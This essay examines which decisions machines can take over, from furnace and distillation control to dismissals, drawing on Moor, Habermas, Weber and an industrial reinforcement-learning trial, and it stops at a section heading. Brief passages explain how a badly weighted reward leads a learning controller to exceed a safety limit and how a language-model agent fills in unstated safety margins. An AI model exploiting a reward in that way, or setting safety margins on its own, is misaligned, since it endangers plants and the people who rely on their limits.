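# The limits of machine decisions, from production processes to social and normative action

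## What counts as a decision, and what makes one autonomous

A machine decision is one in which a technical system selects a course of action without a person choosing in that particular case. This is common in industry, where control systems run chemical plants, scheduling programs assign jobs to machine tools, and cameras reject faulty parts on a conveyor. These are technical decisions, in which the system picks a means to a goal that somebody has already set, and they are good or bad depending on whether the means works. Software now also makes decisions about people, and philosophers, ethics councils and lawmakers have often objected. Many hold that humans should keep certain decisions for themselves, above all those that address other people and what philosophers call normative decisions, which settle what ought to be done.

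In a factory, a controller reads the temperature of a furnace, finds it above the target and cuts the fuel. In the same factory, a program reads six months of output figures, finds one worker below a threshold and sends her a notice of dismissal. Nobody approves either step. Described this way, the two decisions hardly differ, since each consists of a measurement, a comparison and a command. Technical difficulty does not distinguish them either. The furnace may need more advanced mathematics, because its temperature lags behind the fuel supply and varies with the load, whereas a spreadsheet could produce the dismissal.

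The obvious difference between production decisions and social ones is that social decisions concern people rather than things. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) relies a good deal on this difference. The group, which advises the European Commission, did not object to automating production, but held that it is "not appropriate to manage and decide about humans" as we do about objects or data, even where the technology would allow it. That may be right, but it depends on notions of deciding, autonomy and action that engineers and philosophers use in different ways.

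### Deciding in the narrow and the broad sense

Whether a computer decides anything depends on what deciding includes. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, distinguished two senses. In the narrow sense, to decide is to arrive at a course of action by any means, as a person does when a conjuror asks them to pick any card. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating what could be done, evaluating the alternatives, and selecting one on that basis. A sceptic can grant that computers decide in the narrow sense without conceding much, since a tossed coin also "decides" which team kicks off, but denies that computers can weigh alternatives.

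Moor's counter-example was a checkers program by the computer scientist A. L. Samuel. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions. The score was a polynomial, in its simplest form w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ, where each f stands for a feature of the board, such as a configuration of pieces, and each w for that feature's weight. Over many games, some against itself, the program adjusted the weights and tried other features from a stockpile. It began as a poor player and improved until it beat a human champion. A person could play by the same polynomial, though more slowly. Moor called the program's play a paradigm of decision making, and did not think the use of arithmetic to evaluate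 positions was a reason to withdraw the word.

By this test, a furnace controller that simulates several fuel settings and picks the best one makes a fuller decision than a program that dismisses everyone below a fixed threshold, even though the dismissals have more serious consequences. It also helps to identify which decision the machine made. Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when management decided on the layoff and the computer only worked out which 20% of the employees had the least seniority.

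Moor rejected two further objections. He argued that deciding need not be conscious, since a driver in heavy traffic makes many complicated choices while thinking about something else. He also rejected the claim that people make the decisions and only use computers to do so, because it confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them, which involves being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. The voters use the president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. A firm that lets software dismiss its workers has likewise delegated decision-making power and therefore, on Moor's account, control.

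### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers have a fairly settled use of the word "autonomous", which Thomas Christian Bächle set out in *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG. An automatic system reacts to a threshold, as a thermostat does. An automated system follows intricate rules written in advance. An autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to circumstances for which it has no step-by-step instructions. Other definitions focus less on learning and more on supervision. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) cites a definition of autonomy as "the ability to function with minimal or no human intervention after deployment". These uses all describe technical autonomy, a system's capacity to select and carry out means to a given goal without human intervention.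 Technical autonomy comes in degrees, and Bächle distinguished two aspects of it, self-sufficiency, which is the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. For example, a furnace controller may run unattended for a year but have no freedom to change its target temperature.

In *Autonomie in technischen Systemen*, the computer scientist Kreowski (2018) described a formal model of autonomous units from his group's work on logistics in Bremen. The model represents the environment as a graph, a set of points with lines between them. Each unit has rules for changing the graph in its neighbourhood and a control condition that regulates their use. A cooperation condition determines whether the units work in sequence, in parallel or concurrently. The process starts from an initial graph and runs until it reaches a given goal, stated as a logical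 formula. A unit is autonomous in that it can apply any applicable rule without direct influence from the other units, which affect it only by altering the graph and so altering which rules apply. This autonomy does not extend to the goal, which the rules cannot change.

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to set their own ends and bind themselves by reasons. Kreowski took the example of Kant, who held that human beings determine themselves as free and rational, and act only on maxims they could also will as universal law. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies likewise described persons as legislating for themselves, and called it "somewhat of a misnomer" to call artefacts autonomous. A worker who refuses an order because it would endanger a colleague exercises this kind of autonomy, but a controller that lowers the temperature to protect the furnace lining does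 not, because its engineers supplied that aim.

Using one word for both causes confusion. Someone who hears that a system is autonomous may assume it has purposes of its own, and then hold it answerable for what it does. Kreowski complained that writers on technology often conflate the two meanings, some thoughtlessly and some deliberately. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) point to a possible motive for doing this with the related word "agentic". If the public sees AI models as agents, blame can shift from companies and developers to opaque neural networks.

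The opposite mistake is to treat the philosophical definition as though it settled a practical question. Bächle thought that disputes over whether machines are really autonomous lead nowhere, since the parties start from such different premises that one can predict their answers. The European Group's argument is open to this objection. If no artefact is autonomous in the ethical sense, then perhaps none has the moral standing of a person, but it does not follow that a machine may not dismiss a worker. To reach that conclusion, the group needs the further premise that human dignity requires the possibility of meaningful human intervention in matters that concern human beings. This premise concerns the worker, so its strength does not depend on whether the machine is called autonomous.

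### Whether a machine acts

If the program has no purposes of its own, one may doubt that dismissing the worker is something it *does*. Theories of action commonly use intention to distinguish actions from other events. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues give the example of a window. If a woman opens it, we explain this by her purpose, to air the room, but if a gust of wind blows it open, we name only the cause, because the wind had no purpose.

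The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) adopts a strict version of this idea, counting only purposive, intentional and controlled activity as action. On this view, machines have no intentions of their own, so they do not act in the strict sense, however complex their operations and however much they change the world, and they cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. The council declines to adopt a broader usage, on which a system acts once people have fully delegated a decision to it. This is partly because many systems now imitate human activities so well that observers mistake the simulation for an intentional act, which makes imprecise language riskier than it used to be. In discussing software that assigns social services, the council puts the system's "decisions" in quotation marks and observes that people become the objects of these decisions, while the system operates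 as if it were the subject.

The argument is valid, and its weak point is the premise about intentions. The council first introduces this premise as an assumption, then supports it mainly by arguing against functionalism, the view that one can understand mental states completely in terms of what they do. The council thinks functionalism leaves out felt experience and the dependence of human reason on a body and a social life. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says more cautiously that artificial agents are not *known* to have mental states of the kind philosophers have discussed. Functionalists will want a stronger argument than that. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) appeals to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which one explains a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. If the ascription is useful, and perhaps indispensable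 for explaining the behaviour, then on Dennett's criterion this is at least good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. Such evidence can still mislead, and there is hardly any for the furnace controller, since its circuit diagram explains its behaviour just as well.

One can also define agency without referring to minds. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing state), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which features an observer chooses to consider. Fritz and colleagues illustrate this with a program that screens job applications. To an observer who sees the CVs and ratings but not the algorithm,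 the program looks interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and so counts as an agent. If the ratings discriminate by sex, the program is also a moral agent, because its operation has consequences that one can judge morally.

AI researchers mostly work with a broad notion of this kind. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that its conditions for agency are significantly looser than those for humans, and grades systems by how they generate actions, model outcomes and adapt. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, likewise proposes a profile instead of a yes-or-no answer, covering goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Such profiles make systems easier to compare. The dismissal program would rate high on direct impact and close to zero on planning, and a works council would learn more from that than from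 being told that the program is not an agent. Wong (2025) objects, with some justification, that this literature gives ethical and practical reasons for treating artificial systems as agents but does not ask whether artificial agency is possible.

Fritz and colleagues would reserve "agent" for human beings because they think only separate concepts can account for both human responsibility and the moral weight of what computers do. But the choice of word matters less than the heated dispute suggests, because Floridi and Sanders don't require a moral agent to have free will, mental states or responsibility. According to Fritz and colleagues, Floridi holds that if such an agent does harm, its keepers may modify, disconnect or delete it, but it bears no moral responsibility. So neither side lets the factory's management blame the software for an unfair dismissal. We can therefore say that a machine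 can decide, in Moor's broad sense, without settling whether it acts.

### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor treats whether a computer decides *well* as an empirical question. In 1979 he thought nobody knew whether computers would one day match people at most kinds of decision, and he distrusted confident predictions on either side. He was interested in what evidence could answer the question, and he named two kinds: the record of past decisions and the justifications the decision maker offers. How much each counts depends on the standards for the decision.

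Under clear standards, one can classify every decision, or every series of decisions, as correct or incorrect. Moor's example is betting on a horse to win. If a bettor has a good record over enough races in varied conditions, it hardly matters that he cannot explain his picks. Checkers also has clear standards, though Moor noted that one victory over a champion is too little evidence, and that the program would have to play many games against a variety of opponents. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to classify in this way. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", but one can ask her why an essay got a B and judge her answer. The fuzzier the standards, the more an assessment of the decisions depends on the justifications given for them.

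Machines can make decisions even where the standards are fuzzy, and those decisions can be tested. Moor pointed to MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections. It had over 200 rules, each linking a set of preconditions to a conclusion or an action, and it could explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice. Experts disagreed about some therapies, so a perfect record was impossible, but in a preliminary evaluation they found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor allowed that when a machine cannot give reasons for its decisions, studying its program may help to supply them.

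The standard for judging a furnace decision is fairly clear, because the steel either comes out within tolerance or does not, and a month of production yields a record. The standard for a dismissal is much less clear. The firm never observes what the worker would have done had she stayed, and people who agree on all the facts may disagree on whether her illness in March should have counted. The firm could make the standard clear by defining a correct dismissal as one of a worker whose output fell below a certain figure. The program would then score perfectly, but its score would not be evidence that the firm had chosen the figure well.

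Suppose the program gave excellent reasons and experienced managers agreed with nearly all of them. This would establish competence, the ability to make this kind of decision well, but competence alone may not confer legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or affects others. A manager at a rival firm who might judge the worker more accurately than her own employer does would still have no right to dismiss her. Moor's notion of power includes a similar distinction, since it combines position and authority. A company can put a program in the position to dismiss people by connecting it to the payroll and the door locks, but giving it the authority to do so is harder. Moor thought that great competence, say in a medical program that saved many lives, makes a powerful moral case for letting a computer decide, though he would not have let computers choose our basic goals and values.

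For the furnace, whether a machine should decide depends mostly on how well it does the task. The owner may give the task to whatever does it best, within the safety rules, and bears the cost of a spoiled batch. The dismissal raises three questions that may have different answers: whether the machine can decide well, whether it is allowed to decide, and who is responsible for the result.

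## How machines decide in production

An industrial controller repeats the same small decision, often thousands of times a day. It measures the state of a process, predicts what each available action would do, takes the best permitted action and measures again. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. Machines were able to take over this kind of decision long before anyone called them intelligent, largely because of how the loop works.

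### The control loop

Suppose a valve, now 40% open, controls the steam that heats a chemical reactor. The engineers want the mixture at 88.5 °C, a target known as the set-point. The loop begins with a sensor measuring the temperature. The controller then needs a model, a set of equations it uses to forecast how the temperature will respond to the valve. Say the forecast is that in five minutes the mixture will be at 88.2 °C if the valve stays where it is, 88.6 °C if it opens to 45%, and 89.1 °C if it opens to 50%.

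To choose among these, the controller needs an objective function, the quantity that the engineers built it to maximise or minimise. A simple one, which it minimises, is

J = (T − 88.5)² + 0.002 × (Δv)²

where T is the forecast temperature and Δv the change in the valve opening, in percentage points. The first term penalises distance from the set-point. The second penalises large movements, which wear out the valve and disturb neighbouring equipment. Leaving the valve alone scores 0.09, opening it to 45% scores 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, and opening it to 50% scores 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.56, so 45% wins. There are also constraints, which rule out some actions whatever their score. If the temperature must stay below 90 °C, the controller discards any valve position for which the model forecasts more than that.

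The controller now opens the valve to 45%. Five minutes later the sensor reads 88.4 °C, slightly below the forecast, and the controller starts the next round from that measurement. This feedback lets a controller work well with a mediocre model, because it corrects each forecasting error before many more accumulate.

The weight of 0.002 determines which action the controller chooses. Had the engineers doubled it, opening the valve to 45% would have scored 0.11 and the controller would not have moved the valve. The machine selects the action using criteria that people set beforehand.

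Many controllers are simpler than this. The standard type, proportional-integral-derivative or PID control, makes no explicit forecast. It takes the error e, the gap between set-point and measurement, and computes its output as

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, and engineers tune a constant for each term to suit the process. According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, PID control works poorly when several outside disturbances occur at once or the target changes often. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and passes set-points to the PID loops. It also works poorly in some conditions, such as rapid vaporisation or major changes in the composition of the materials. Experienced operators then switch off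 the automation and work the valves themselves.

### What a steadier process is worth

Suppose now that profit from the reactor rises by €100 an hour for each extra degree, up to a safety limit of 90 °C. With a set-point of exactly 90 °C, the mixture would be over the limit about half the time, because its temperature fluctuates. The engineers therefore keep the set-point three standard deviations below the limit, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely the temperature scatters around its average. In general,

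set-point = limit − k × σ

where σ is the standard deviation and k the number of standard deviations that the engineers want as a margin. Under the old controller σ is 0.5 °C, so the set-point is 90 − 1.5 = 88.5 °C. A learning controller cuts σ to 0.2 °C, and the set-point can rise to 90 − 0.6 = 89.4 °C. The extra 0.9 °C is worth €90 an hour, or €720,000 over a year of 8,000 operating hours. Yokogawa makes the same point without figures when it observes that smaller deviations allow a plant to run closer to its limits.

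People chose both the limit and the margin, and other choices would have given other set-points. If the fluctuations follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the possibilities look like this:

| Margin k | Set-point at σ = 0.5 °C | Set-point at σ = 0.2 °C | Gain per hour | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0 °C | 89.6 °C | €60 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 88.5 °C | 89.4 °C | €90 | 0.13% |
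| 4 | 88.0 °C | 89.2 °C | €120 | 0.003% |

The firm could also have earned more without a new controller by cutting the margin from three standard deviations to two. This would have raised the old set-point by half a degree, worth €50 an hour, but the reactor would have spent about 180 hours a year above the limit instead of 11. Nothing in the control loop determines whether that is worthwhile, since it depends on what an hour above the limit may cost and who bears the cost.

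The higher set-point also carries a risk. The learning controller keeps the same margin in standard deviations, but the margin in degrees has shrunk from 1.5 to 0.6. A fault that suddenly adds one degree would have taken the old process to 89.5 °C, which is within the limit, but would take the new one to 90.4 °C, which is over it. The new set-point is therefore as safe as the old one only if the measured fluctuations include the kinds of disturbance that could push the process over the limit, and a few calm months of data may not contain any.

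### What learning changes

In the loop described so far, engineers write the model and the computer searches for the best action. With reinforcement learning, the computer also works out its own policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state of the process. An algorithm tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. It uses these trials to build the policy and adjust it to increase the total reward it can expect over time. Engineers do not have to specify, for example, how far to open the valve when a cold front arrives.

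The engineers then influence the goal mainly through the reward. Suppose they award the reactor's controller 100 points an hour for each degree above 80 °C and deduct 150 points for each hour above the limit of 90 °C. Running at 89.4 °C earns 940 points an hour, but running at 92 °C earns 1,200 − 150 = 1,050. The better the controller learns, the more reliably it will break the limit. A deduction of 10,000 points would prevent this. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed a learning controller with Yokogawa, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning. In his view, it should incorporate detailed knowledge of process control.

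Language-model agents would change other parts of the loop. Such an agent is a program built around a model trained on text. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out by calling other software. In a chemical plant, it might read the shift log and the alarm list and then enter a new set-point. The objective would be a sentence, such as "run as hot as is safe this week", which the agent would have to turn into numbers. That sentence does not specify whether "safe" means a margin of two standard deviations or three, so unless somebody sets the figure, the software makes a choice that engineers used to make.

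The range of possible actions also grows. A valve controller can only set a valve between fully closed and fully open, whereas an agent can issue any command that the connected programs accept. How much this matters depends on the agent's role in the plant. Yokogawa distinguishes AI that moves the valves directly, AI that enters set-points for conventional controllers, and AI that suggests set-points to human operators. An agent that takes several seconds to respond is better suited to entering or suggesting set-points than to moving valves. If it enters them, engineers can still restrict it to a range of, say, 88 to 89.4 °C.

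### A chemical plant under a learning controller

In 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tested a reinforcement-learning controller at a working plant in Japan. It ran a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The task was difficult because the two substances boiled at similar temperatures and rain or snow could suddenly upset the process. The controller had to hold the liquid in the column at a suitable level, keep the product within specification and use as much waste heat as possible. PID and advanced process control had not managed this, so operators had been choosing the valve settings and entering them by hand.

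The project took a year and a half, most of it preparation. The partners built a simulator from the plant's design data, and the algorithm, called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, learned its policy there. They then checked the policy against past operating data, including what it would have done when problems had occurred. Next they ran it on live data to check whether it was stable, whether the product would meet the specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. They connected it to the valves only after these checks. It controlled the column for 35 consecutive days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies reported that the column produced only goods fit for shipment and that people basically only had to monitor it.

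The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year. By then JSR had sold the business to ENEOS, and in March 2023 the renamed company, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that control remained stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C, and that the same policy still worked after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Steam consumption and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control.

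These results come from the company that sells the system and from its customer. The 40% refers only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it does not measure the saving across the plant, and the companies published no figures for yield. They also did not describe a comparison in which operators and the controller took turns under the same conditions, which would have shown how much of the saving was due to the controller. Still, the customer, who could see the data, adopted the system after nearly a year of operation. This is a respectable record on a task that has clear standards and that conventional automation had failed to do.

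### The safety system around the controller

So that the plant's safety did not depend on the learned policy, the partners kept the existing interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. They ran the policy inside a conventional production control system that works with emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. They also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

Engineers add separate protection to controllers because two unreliable safeguards can be reliable together if they fail independently. Suppose a reactor's controller lets the temperature climb to a dangerous level once in ten years, and an emergency device that shuts off the steam fails one time in a hundred. An accident will then occur about once in a thousand years. But if both rely on the same sensor, and it sticks at 88 °C, the controller will keep heating the mixture and the emergency device will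 not shut off the steam. The expected time between accidents then falls from a thousand years to the life of the sensor. An independent safety system therefore has its own sensor, logic and valve.

Independence matters even more when the controller has learned its own rule. In his chapter of *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, 2019), a German volume on autonomous systems at work, Peter Brödner pointed out that a trained neural network's behaviour follows entirely from its structure and algorithm, yet even its developers cannot trace how it reaches a particular result. He also described how researchers used brightly patterned spectacles to fool a face-recognition network, which misidentified a man as the actress Milla Jovovich. A plant controller is a different sort of program and may not share this weakness. But engineers can hardly test a learned policy in every state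 that a plant might reach. They can quite thoroughly test a device that closes the steam valve at 95 °C, and it works the same way however the controller came to overheat the reactor.

All this depends on the system having a safe state to return to. A column can stop, although production is lost and restarting it takes some trouble. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, and switching off its engines would be worse than most autopilot errors.

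### When a production decision can be delegated

The loop can take over such decisions only if it has an objective function, so the people concerned must agree on a goal, including how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Yokogawa lists handling conflicting targets, such as high quality and low energy use, among the strengths of its algorithm. An algorithm can find the best compromise once somebody has specified how much each target matters. If the production manager and the energy manager disagree about that, the controller will follow the preferences of whoever wrote the reward function.

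The results must also be measurable, since the controller corrects only the errors that show up in its data. The level in the column, the purity of the product and the consumption of steam can all be measured. When engineers have to measure a substitute for what they care about, the controller will improve the substitute. A polishing robot that is rewarded for shine, as measured by a camera, may produce shiny parts that are too thin.

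Feedback has to come soon enough for errors to be corrected before they do much damage. A controller that adjusted the column every five minutes would have made about 10,000 adjustments in 840 hours, each with a result to learn from. But running the reactor at 89.4 °C instead of 88.5 °C might corrode the vessel slightly faster, and inspectors might not discover this for five years. A machine that controls the temperature well from minute to minute can therefore still be badly placed to judge its effect on the vessel.

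The setting must also be bounded, meaning that the situations that arise resemble those for which engineers designed or trained the system. Board games such as Go are the extreme case, because the rules fix exactly which moves are legal in every position. Brödner reports that the program AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could simulate up to 2.4 million games in a minute, but he warns against inferring that machines will outdo people elsewhere. Factories are less bounded than a Go board but more bounded than a city street. In the same volume, Detlef Gerst gives the example of a program that learns to tell lorries from cars using photographs in which, by chance, the lorries stand under rain clouds and the cars in sunshine. The program may then mistake a bicycle under rain clouds for a lorry. A camera that inspects parts on a conveyor could make the same kind of error if the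 lighting changed, although a factory, unlike a street, can keep its lighting constant.

Even a perfectly bounded problem may be too large to solve exactly. One machine tool can process twenty jobs in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a computer checking a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all. Cleverer methods avoid checking every order, but as Kreowski points out, almost all planning and scheduling problems are NP-hard, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Programmers therefore rely on the worst case being rare, have the program break off and try something else, or use heuristics, rules of thumb that give fast answers at an unknown distance from the correct one. Kreowski considers this unacceptable where errors cannot be tolerated. The warning is sound for critical applications but has less force in a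 workshop, where an "incorrect" schedule may just take a few minutes longer than the best one. Human planners also use rules of thumb because they cannot check every order either.

Kreowski's warning does establish that errors must be containable. A plant can hold back a bad batch before shipment, and a safety system can stop a reactor before it bursts. Containability partly compensates for weakness in the other conditions. If feedback is slow or the setting varies, a firm may still delegate a decision whose worst outcome is a tray of scrap. But if even one error could be impossible to contain, that may be reason enough to leave the decision to people, even when the machine is usually better at it.

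### Tacit knowledge and unplanned situations

Many people who study industrial work doubt that real plants satisfy these conditions. Experienced workers know things about a process that no sensor records and that they could not fully explain, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. The sociologist Norbert Huchler, another contributor to the volume, draws on studies of the chemical industry in which workers described judging the state of a plant by smells, noises, shades of colour in the basins and a tension they felt in the air, as well as by the instruments. Some could tell from the smoke on their way to work. Huchler argues that such knowledge exists only in practical action, and that nobody can convert it into data without losing something essential. If he is right, adding sensors cannot give a controller all the information a good operator uses.

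Engineers answer that a machine can do the operator's job without having the operator's knowledge. The Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, an expert panel that reported to the German government's advisory body on innovation, regarded machine learning as essential to autonomous systems because programmers could hardly specify a sensible reaction to every situation. The distillation column supports this. Its operators had been setting the valves from experience, the kind of skill that is supposed to resist automation because it is tacit. The algorithm needed a simulator and a way of scoring the results, but it found a policy that worked without anyone first putting the operators' experience into words.

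Huchler can accept most of this. He distinguishes between replacing human work and providing a functional equivalent, which achieves the same effect by a different route. His example is pushing a cylinder into a tight hole. A person finds the hole quickly and jiggles the cylinder in, while a robot arm needs a great many attempts. Once the robot has learned the movement, however, it can repeat it with vibrations too fast to see, and engineers can copy the skill to other arms. Huchler says the robot overtakes the person because constant repetition changes what the task requires from adaptability to reproducibility.

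The objection is then weaker but still has some force. An equivalent reproduces the effect its designers chose to measure, but a worker may have been doing other useful things at the same time. An operator who adjusts a valve may also notice that a pump sounds wrong. A year of stable liquid levels doesn't show how often operators used to notice such problems, or whether anybody still does. Huchler found something similar in office work. Managers at health insurers hoped that software would eventually process up to 80% of claims without human involvement, yet the number of staff they needed remained surprisingly constant. Someone had to train, check and maintain the system, and staff were left with the difficult cases, with no routine work in between to provide relief.

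Brödner also takes up the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's argument, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), that when automation works well, operators get little practice and lose the competence they will need when it fails. Studies of control rooms, aircraft and automated driving provide many examples. Brödner reports that people who must suddenly take over need seven to ten seconds to understand the situation, during which a car at 150 km/h travels up to 400 metres. This is a problem for one of the panel's own rules, that people must be able to take back control at any time, because being allowed to intervene is of little use to people who no longer know how.

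Before the column's controller went live, the partners asked veteran operators to check it, using their tacit knowledge to test the system that would take over the work. But JSR said it turned to automation partly because its experienced staff were ageing and there were too few people to replace them. Operators who have only watched the controller will be less able to judge its successor. Drills on a simulator and regular spells of manual operation should slow this loss of skill, and a firm that has delegated the routine work has good reason to pay for them.

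It is harder to assess how the system would handle unplanned situations. Yokogawa claims only that it can handle new situations "to a certain extent". The year of operation included snow, summer heat and a modified plant, but these were variations on conditions for which the partners had prepared. The year is much weaker evidence of how the system would respond to a contaminated delivery or an earthquake. Huchler cites the engineer Edward Lee, who holds that the physical world will never be as predictable as software and that designers should therefore aim for robustness. In a plant, this means detecting that the process has left its familiar range and shutting it down, which requires no understanding of what went wrong. This solution is convincing for a distillation column but much less so for a machine that cannot stop safely. For such a machine, the loss of human skill becomes a serious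 argument against delegating decisions to it.

Engineers can also make unexpected events rarer by adapting the surroundings to the machine. In a factory this is ordinary engineering, and the owner can filter the raw material, fence off the robot and fix the lamps above the conveyor. On a street it also means standardising how people behave. Huchler observes that self-driving traffic would be easiest to achieve if every vehicle carried compatible technology and pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights. He regards changing the surroundings as a typical reaction to the limits of technical systems and warns that it can reduce variety, quality and individual freedom.

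## What makes an action social

A controller can run a furnace or a distillation column because engineers can say in advance what the process should produce and then measure the result. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called this kind of activity making (poiesis) and contrasted it with doing (praxis). Making aims at a product separate from the activity. A shipbuilder works for the sake of the ship, and a buyer can judge the ship without knowing anything about the builder. The end of doing is acting well itself, so Aristotle thought the agent's own state matters in a way it does not in a craft. Someone who returns a lost purse only because a policeman is watching achieves the same result as an honest person, but on Aristotle's view he has not acted honestly, because he did not choose the act for its own sake.

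If a machine builds a ship as good as one built by people, the buyer loses nothing. It is less obvious that a machine could return a purse honestly. But this distinction between making something and acting well does not identify social action, since a person can act well alone, for instance by eating moderately at home, and making a ship may involve hundreds of people.

### Acting with others in view

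The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Definition of Sociology* (posthumous edition, 1994), defined action as any behaviour to which a person attaches a subjective meaning, including deliberately doing nothing. An action is social insofar as its meaning relates to the behaviour of others, which guides its course. In his best-known example, a mere collision between two cyclists resembles a natural event, but the cyclists act socially if they try to avoid each other, or if they trade insults or calmly discuss the damage afterwards.

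If a delivery robot took the place of one cyclist, its camera would detect the other cyclist, its software would predict his path, and it would swerve. To an observer, it would do what a person on a bicycle would have done. By Weber's definition, the swerve would not be a social action unless the robot attached some meaning to it. Weber held that people can understand a machine only through the meaning that its production and use have for human action, so the swerve would be explained by the engineers' wish to prevent accidents. The German Ethics Council's concept of action is similarly strict.

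It is hard to establish when a subjective meaning is present. Weber admitted that no sharp line separates meaningful action from reaction, and that people mostly act only half aware of what they mean by it. Biologists can describe what the "workers" and "soldiers" in an insect colony contribute to its survival, but Weber doubted that anyone could learn much about the insects' states of mind. The robot presents much the same problem. Sociologists can use the definition to decide what to study, but it is hard to use as a test for machines.

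### Work and interaction

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between work and interaction is easier to apply, because it depends on the kind of rule that governs an action and on what happens when someone breaks it. Honneth (1991) quotes his definitions in *The Critique of Power*. Habermas defines "work" as choosing effective means to an end, under technical rules based on empirical knowledge. These rules imply predictions about observable events, which prove correct or incorrect. He defines "interaction" as communicative action under norms that at least two people understand and recognise, and that define what each may expect of the other. *Recognition and resistance*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, connects this distinction with Aristotle by describing interaction as praxis and the engagement with objects as poiesis.

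A technical rule is valid if certain statements about the world are true, whereas a norm is valid because people recognise the obligation. If a warehouse worker breaks a technical rule by stacking a pallet too high, the only penalty is that the stack topples. A lorry driver who jumps the queue at the loading bay makes no technical mistake, since his lorry loads as quickly as any other. But the other drivers object, the foreman may send him to the back, and everyone expects him to explain himself. If he says that his cargo of fish is thawing and they accept this, he may keep his place, whereas no explanation would have kept the pallet upright.

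Strategic action falls in between. A driver who falsely announces that gate 4 is about to open, so that the others leave the queue, acts socially in Weber's sense because he takes account of their behaviour. But he calculates their reactions as an engineer calculates those of a boiler, and his plan works only if he conceals it. Strategic action need not be dishonest, as in haggling, where each side knows that the other wants the best price. In *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), Habermas grouped strategies with technical rules, since both depend on correct calculation. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he classified both strategic and communicative action as social, the first oriented to success and the second to reaching an understanding.

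Habermas's view of which of these activities machines could take over drew on the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen's idea that technology extends the human body, as Oraldi (2023) explains in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*. A hammer adds strength to the arm, and a washing machine replaces washing by hand. On this view, people have transferred work to machines step by step throughout history, and a self-adjusting controller is a late step in that process. Habermas worried about technocracy, in which governments treat questions about how people want to live as problems of efficiency and remove them from public debate. His distinction can also be used to construct an argument about whether a machine could join that debate, a question he was not asking.

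### From interaction to a limit on machines

The argument runs:

1. To take part in interaction as a partner, one must raise claims to validity and answer for them when somebody challenges them.
2. Machines cannot do this.
3. Therefore machines cannot take part in interaction as partners.

The first premise comes from Habermas's theory of what speakers do when they try to reach an understanding. Suppose a dispatcher tells a customer, "Your pallet will arrive on Thursday." She claims that this is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she means it. The customer can dispute each claim. He may have heard that the lorry has broken down, doubt that she has the authority to commit the depot, or suspect that she only wants to end the call. If he disputes a claim, she must give him a reason or withdraw what she said. Habermas thinks that people can coordinate their actions by talking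 because each can rely on the other to justify or withdraw what they say.

A defender of the second premise can argue that a speaker must grasp what would count against the claim, undertake to defend it, and recognise the norms she invokes. Producing the sentence is not enough, since a label printer can do that. Enforcing a norm is not enough either, since a car park barrier enforces the rule that drivers pay before leaving without recognising the rule.

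Even if both premises hold, it follows only that a machine cannot be a partner, not that people are forbidden to use one. A limit on delegation requires a further premise, for instance that certain decisions are acceptable only if the people affected can challenge them before someone who is able to answer. The argument also does not rule out strategic action by machines. A pricing program that predicts how rivals will respond to a discount treats them just as a calculating merchant would, without claiming anything to anyone. Weber's definition would still exclude the program, because it requires a subjective meaning.

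### A pallet, a promise and an apology

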